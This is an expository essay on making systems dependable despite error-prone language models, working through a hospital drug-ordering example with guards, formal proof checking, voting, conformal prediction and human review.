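Engineers often build dependable systems out of parts they expect to go wrong sometimes. To explain how this works, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a model's tendency to misread an abbreviation. It can cause an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if the system does something wrong as a result. For example, it is an error if the hospital's model proposes a warfarin dose for the wrong day, and it becomes a failure when the entry reaches the schedule that nurses follow.

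Makers of aircraft software mainly try to prevent faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think this can't be the main strategy for AI, because nobody understands the models well enough. They recommend fault tolerance, which means catching errors before they cause failures. If that doesn't work, the system should fail safely, as a train does by stopping.

### Guards

A guard checks another component's output and blocks or replaces it if the check fails. Suppose the model gets one drug order in 100 wrong, and a guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors. The share of orders that go wrong is then

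1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

This is correct only if the guard's miss rate applies to the errors this model makes. A supplier might test the guard on planted mistakes, such as swapped drug names, and find that it misses one in 1,000. But suppose a tenth of the model's real errors come from unclear notes that the guard also misreads half the time. The guard then misses 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%, of the model's errors. One order in 2,000 goes wrong, 50 times the expected rate.

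Measuring the guard properly takes as many orders as measuring the whole system. By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need to see the guard catch 3,000 real errors in a row, and the model would have to process about 300,000 orders to make that many. Yet 300,000 orders without a failure would already show directly that at most one in 100,000 goes wrong. So a guard can make failures much rarer, but showing that it has done so takes just as much testing unless there are other reasons to trust the guard.

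For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards that engineers can understand completely. One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. AI flies the aircraft, but a conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is leaving the block, and a conventional guidance system can then take over. Neither conventional system needs any information about why the AI chose its course.

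The hospital could use a fixed rule in the same way, such as "No warfarin on the day before an operation unless a pharmacist approves it." The rule uses only the drug's code and the operating list, so it would stop a dangerous dose on Tuesday for the patient with surgery on Wednesday, whichever word the model had misread. It would also stop some doses that the doctor wanted, and it wouldn't help a patient who needs warfarin but doesn't get it because the model mistook "continue" for "hold".

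A rule about dangerous results can also guard against mistakes that nobody has seen before. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If language models are like the second system, as Bloomfield and Rushby suspect, adding a rule after each incident would leave most of the danger in place.

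A guard that compares entries with the note would probably be another language model, and it would also need the note to be accurate. OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper can add phrases that nobody said, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs in medical records. A guard that compared the schedule with a faulty transcript would find no discrepancy.

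Guards also stop correct entries. Suppose this one stops 1% of them. Out of 100,000 orders, it stops 999 of the 1,000 wrong entries and 990 of the 99,000 correct ones, so about half its alarms are real. If the model improves to one error in 10,000 orders, the same guard stops about 10 wrong entries and 1,000 correct ones. Only about one alarm in 100 is then real, and staff who notice this may start approving every entry it stops.

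Putting other layers in front of crude guards can make them tolerable. A nuclear power station has a control system to run the plant, a limitation system to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system for when that fails. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the shutdown system alone guarantees the safety target, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. In the hospital, a second language model could flag suspicious entries before the fixed rule had to act. Staff wouldn't have to trust this model much where the rule also applies. But the rule doesn't cover a wrongly withheld dose, so no later check would catch one that the second model missed.

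### Checking the result instead of the model

For some tasks, a conventional program can check the model's whole answer. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in the formal language Lean, a small, well-tested program accepts or rejects every step. A model that fails nine times in ten is then slow and expensive to use but not dangerous.

Programmers can use the same method for software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with conventional tools to prove facts about seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. In one case, the model replaced a one-line command in the original proof with 29 steps. The extra length doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, though a mathematician might find it clumsy.

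Fixed rules can also take over part of a task. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks confidentiality agreements against a company's policies. It turns each policy into logical rules and small questions about the contract. Language models answer the questions, and a conventional program applies the rules. The hospital's model could likewise supply only the drug, the action and the date to a verified schedule program like the one described earlier. A wrong date would still produce a wrong schedule.

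All these checks depend on a formal statement of what people want, and somebody or something has to translate ordinary language into it, which brings back the problem of meaning. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the user had in mind. Formal semantics could supply exact rules for translating a small, fixed part of English, but doctors use more of the language than that. Even experts find this translation difficult. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the seL4 team had to revise its specification many times before it matched what the kernel was supposed to do.

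*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty translation. A textbook says that if a nonempty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix (the matrix that works like the number 1). A language model translated this into Lean almost word for word. The textbook assumed that the matrices had inverses, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero. In the Lean version, a set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition, though it doesn't contain the identity matrix. Lean accepted the translated statement as well formed, even though it was false.

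### How accurate is the translation?

Zhang and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their main system was GPT-5.2 with tools for looking up definitions and trying out code in Lean. It produced valid Lean for 198 statements (87.2%), and two language-model judges, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 131 of these (57.7% of the total) as faithful to the original. Three human reviewers examined the 67 rejected translations, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong. At least 27% of the valid translations therefore differed in meaning from the textbook statements.

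With feedback from Lean, GPT-5.2 produced more valid translations, but the judges rejected a larger share of them. Without tools, it produced valid Lean for 54 statements, and the judges rejected 9 of the translations. With Lean's error messages, it produced valid Lean for 203, and the judges rejected 76. The judges accepted 82.9% of translations when the system with feedback finished in one or two steps, but only 11.5% when it took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably explain some of this drop. But a hospital should be wary of letting a model retry until a guard approves. If the model misreads a note every time, and the guard has a one in 1,000 chance of missing each wrong entry, then the chance that a wrong entry gets through in 20 independent tries is about 2%.

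Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements without tools, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found that only 4 of the 54 rejections were real translation errors. Most of the rejections were therefore the judge's mistakes, as in the hospital example, where the model improved and the guard didn't. Zhang and colleagues didn't check the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

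Results in other areas depend heavily on how clear the original text is. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English into a logic for describing the order of events, and it was 96.4% and 100% accurate on two strict sets of examples. But its developers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. That makes sense for measuring a translator, but a hospital using one would also need it to handle unclear notes.

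*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested a system that decides whether programs match their descriptions. The system proved that 70% of 103 correct programs were correct and found the fault in 46% of 103 buggy ones. About 6% of its "correct" verdicts were wrong, even though each rested on a formal proof. Most of the wrong verdicts, on both correct and buggy programs, came from misstating which inputs a program had to handle.

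Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, detected some ambiguities automatically. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A conventional program then looked for situations in which the translations disagreed. For instance, if a requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, one translation might allow exactly 40 °C while another forbids it. Twelve of the 64 requirements had more than one reading. The model then rewrote these twelve until its translations agreed, and the rewrites went to a person for review.

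This method is promising for the hospital, because "until Thursday" also leaves unclear whether the endpoint is included. However, five matching translations show only that the model reads the sentence consistently. Hall and Eiers also had the model translate its logic back into English and then into logic again, and all 64 requirements came through unchanged. That test can't detect a mistake in the first translation. If the model had written 44 °C instead of 40 °C, it would probably have kept 44 °C through the other two steps.

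### Voting

Another way to tolerate errors is to get several answers and take the majority. If three answers are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. (This counts all wrong answers as if they agreed, which is the worst case.)

Now suppose that half of each error rate is shared. On 5% of the notes, all three answers are wrong. On the rest, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more voters can't bring this below 5%, because they all fail on that same 5% of the notes.

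Different language models seem to make correlated errors, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies as evidence of this. In their own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the second judge rarely changed the result. Most of those translations were probably right, which would explain much of the agreement. But when an expert checked 70 translations from one system that both judges had accepted, 3 were wrong.

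Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a varied group of systems is usually more reliable than one system, but point out that combining their answers can create new problems. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software that combined their readings kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so the car never correctly predicted her path.

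### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made a mistake once in 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

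Meyerson and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, produce one move per call. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. For every move, the system kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with probability

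pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This is because any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a counterpart in which every right vote is wrong and every wrong vote is right. The counterpart ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. If the error rate is one in 1,000 and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The system would then have about a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake, and it did so.

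The formula assumes independent errors, and Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves. It never got the same move wrong both times. But by the 3/n rule, there could still be up to 3 such moves in 10,000, or about 300 in the whole puzzle. In the full run, some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded long or badly formatted answers, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

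This result shows that an unreliable component can do a very long job perfectly, but the task was unusually well suited to this approach. The instructions gave the model a strategy, and the positions of the disks were all the context it needed. Every move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count identical votes. Meyerson and colleagues already knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate before they started. They acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle, and that nobody knows which important tasks people can break into such simple steps.

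Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one on every step. Suppose a model reads "until Thursday" as the doctor meant it 40% of the time, and always chooses the same wrong reading otherwise. If a reading needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one wins 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23%, of the time. Voting makes the result for that note worse, and requiring a larger lead would make it worse still.

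### Declining to answer

The model could also pass difficult notes to a person. Suppose it gets 10 orders in 1,000 wrong, and the hospital sends the 100 orders with the lowest confidence scores to a pharmacist. If these include 9 of the 10 errors, the other 900 orders contain one error, a rate of 0.11%. But if the scores are unrelated to which orders are wrong, the rate stays at 1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence ratings in the Princeton tests would have been almost as unhelpful.

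Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee even when a model's confidence scores are bad. Instead of one answer, it produces a set of possible answers. The hospital first collects n old notes with known correct entries. It gives each one a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct entry, so higher scores mean worse predictions. With 999 old notes and a permitted error rate α of 1%, it uses the 990th lowest score as a cut-off. For a new note, it keeps every possible entry that scores no higher than the cut-off. Then

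P(the set contains the correct entry) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the old notes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 1,000 notes is equally likely. The new note's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be larger.

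The hospital might file an entry automatically when the set contains only one, and ask the doctor otherwise. However, the guarantee limits the error rate across all notes, but not within the group that gets a single entry. Out of 1,000 notes, it allows about 10 sets that leave out the correct entry. If 500 notes get a single entry, all 10 mistakes could be among them, which would make 2% of the automatic entries wrong. The mistakes could also all involve one rare drug.

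Strict targets also need a lot of data. For an error rate of one in 100,000, the hospital needs at least 99,999 old notes with known correct entries, or the method has to include every possible entry in every set. The guarantee also stops applying if doctors start using a new abbreviation, because the new notes are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

### Human review

Guards and abstention both rely on a person to deal with the cases they pass on. Many organisations go further and have someone check everything. This may work while errors are common but work less well once they become rare. If one entry in 100,000 is wrong, a pharmacist who checks 200 a day will see, on average, one mistake every 500 working days. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people in this position typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely.

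People can also miss evidence in front of them once they have formed an idea of what is happening. In 1989, a British Midland airliner had an engine failure that filled the cabin with smoke. On older versions of the aircraft, smoke would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so the pilots shut that one down. But several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine. The plane crashed near Kegworth in England, and 47 people died.

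Experts with plenty of time also disagree. Any two of Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of translations in a random sample. In another set, a majority of the reviewers accepted two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong. One left out a condition that the statement needed to be true.

Reviewers judge a decision more accurately when they can see what it will do. The rules that determine who can use which files and services in a computer system are hard to read, and a small change can give the wrong people access. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) present a tool that calculates which requests a set of rules allows and describes them in a readable form. On the hardest part of a test in which people reviewed rule changes, the tool raised their accuracy from 39% to 93%.

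The hospital could similarly show the doctor the result of the order before saving it: "No warfarin on Tuesday or Wednesday. Next dose on Thursday evening." This would be much better than sending the note to a pharmacist later, because the doctor is the only reviewer who knows what the note was supposed to mean. But doctors may get into the habit of clicking "yes" without reading. To measure this, the hospital could occasionally show a deliberately wrong entry, count how many doctors approve it, and keep it out of the schedule.

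### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much stronger assurance, called guaranteed safe AI. This approach requires a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that none will occur.

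Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, which seems fair for systems that deal with people in open-ended ways. For the drug schedule, the world model would have to cover what doctors mean by their notes, how nurses respond to the schedule, and what warfarin does to patients. Nobody has such a model, and if someone built one, the guarantee would apply to real patients only as far as the model fitted them. Barwise described this gap between model and reality for computers, but it would be much wider here.

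The charge is weaker for narrow uses. The guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside its airspace also relies on a model of the world and a specification, but both are simple enough for engineers to check. For the hospital, it is realistic today to prove that no schedule entry can break the rule about operations, but not that every entry matches what the doctor meant. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could reasonably reply that research might extend the first kind of proof to larger problems, but a hospital can't rely on that yet.

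### Which uses are suitable?

A component that only usually works is easiest to use safely when someone can check its results, the system has a safe fallback if a result fails the check, and people can undo the harm from mistakes the check misses.

| Use of a language model | Can someone check the result? | Is there a safe fallback? | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem already stated in Lean | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes, discard the attempt | There is hardly any |
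| Turning spoken requests into railway signal settings | Yes, for collisions: conventional equipment can block conflicting routes | Yes, stop the trains | Not after a collision |
| Advising people about benefits | Partly, against the rules and their records | Yes, refer them to an official | Partly: the office can repay money, but not always reverse an eviction |
| Entering drug orders | Partly, by asking the doctor and applying fixed rules | Usually, ask before saving the entry | Often not |

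The railway example shows that a use can be acceptable even when the worst harm is permanent, as long as the check and the fallback are strong enough. If the model misunderstood a request, the equipment would still keep trains off conflicting routes, and the worst likely result would be a delay. The benefits office has weaker checks, but it can correct many mistakes if people can easily report them and the office responds quickly.

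Whether a fallback is safe can depend on the situation. Asking the doctor about "until Thursday" takes a minute on an ordinary afternoon. But if a patient is bleeding badly and needs a drug to reverse the warfarin, waiting for an answer could be more dangerous than acting on the more likely reading. The hospital would need a separate procedure for emergencies, probably one in which staff give the order face to face and the software only records it.
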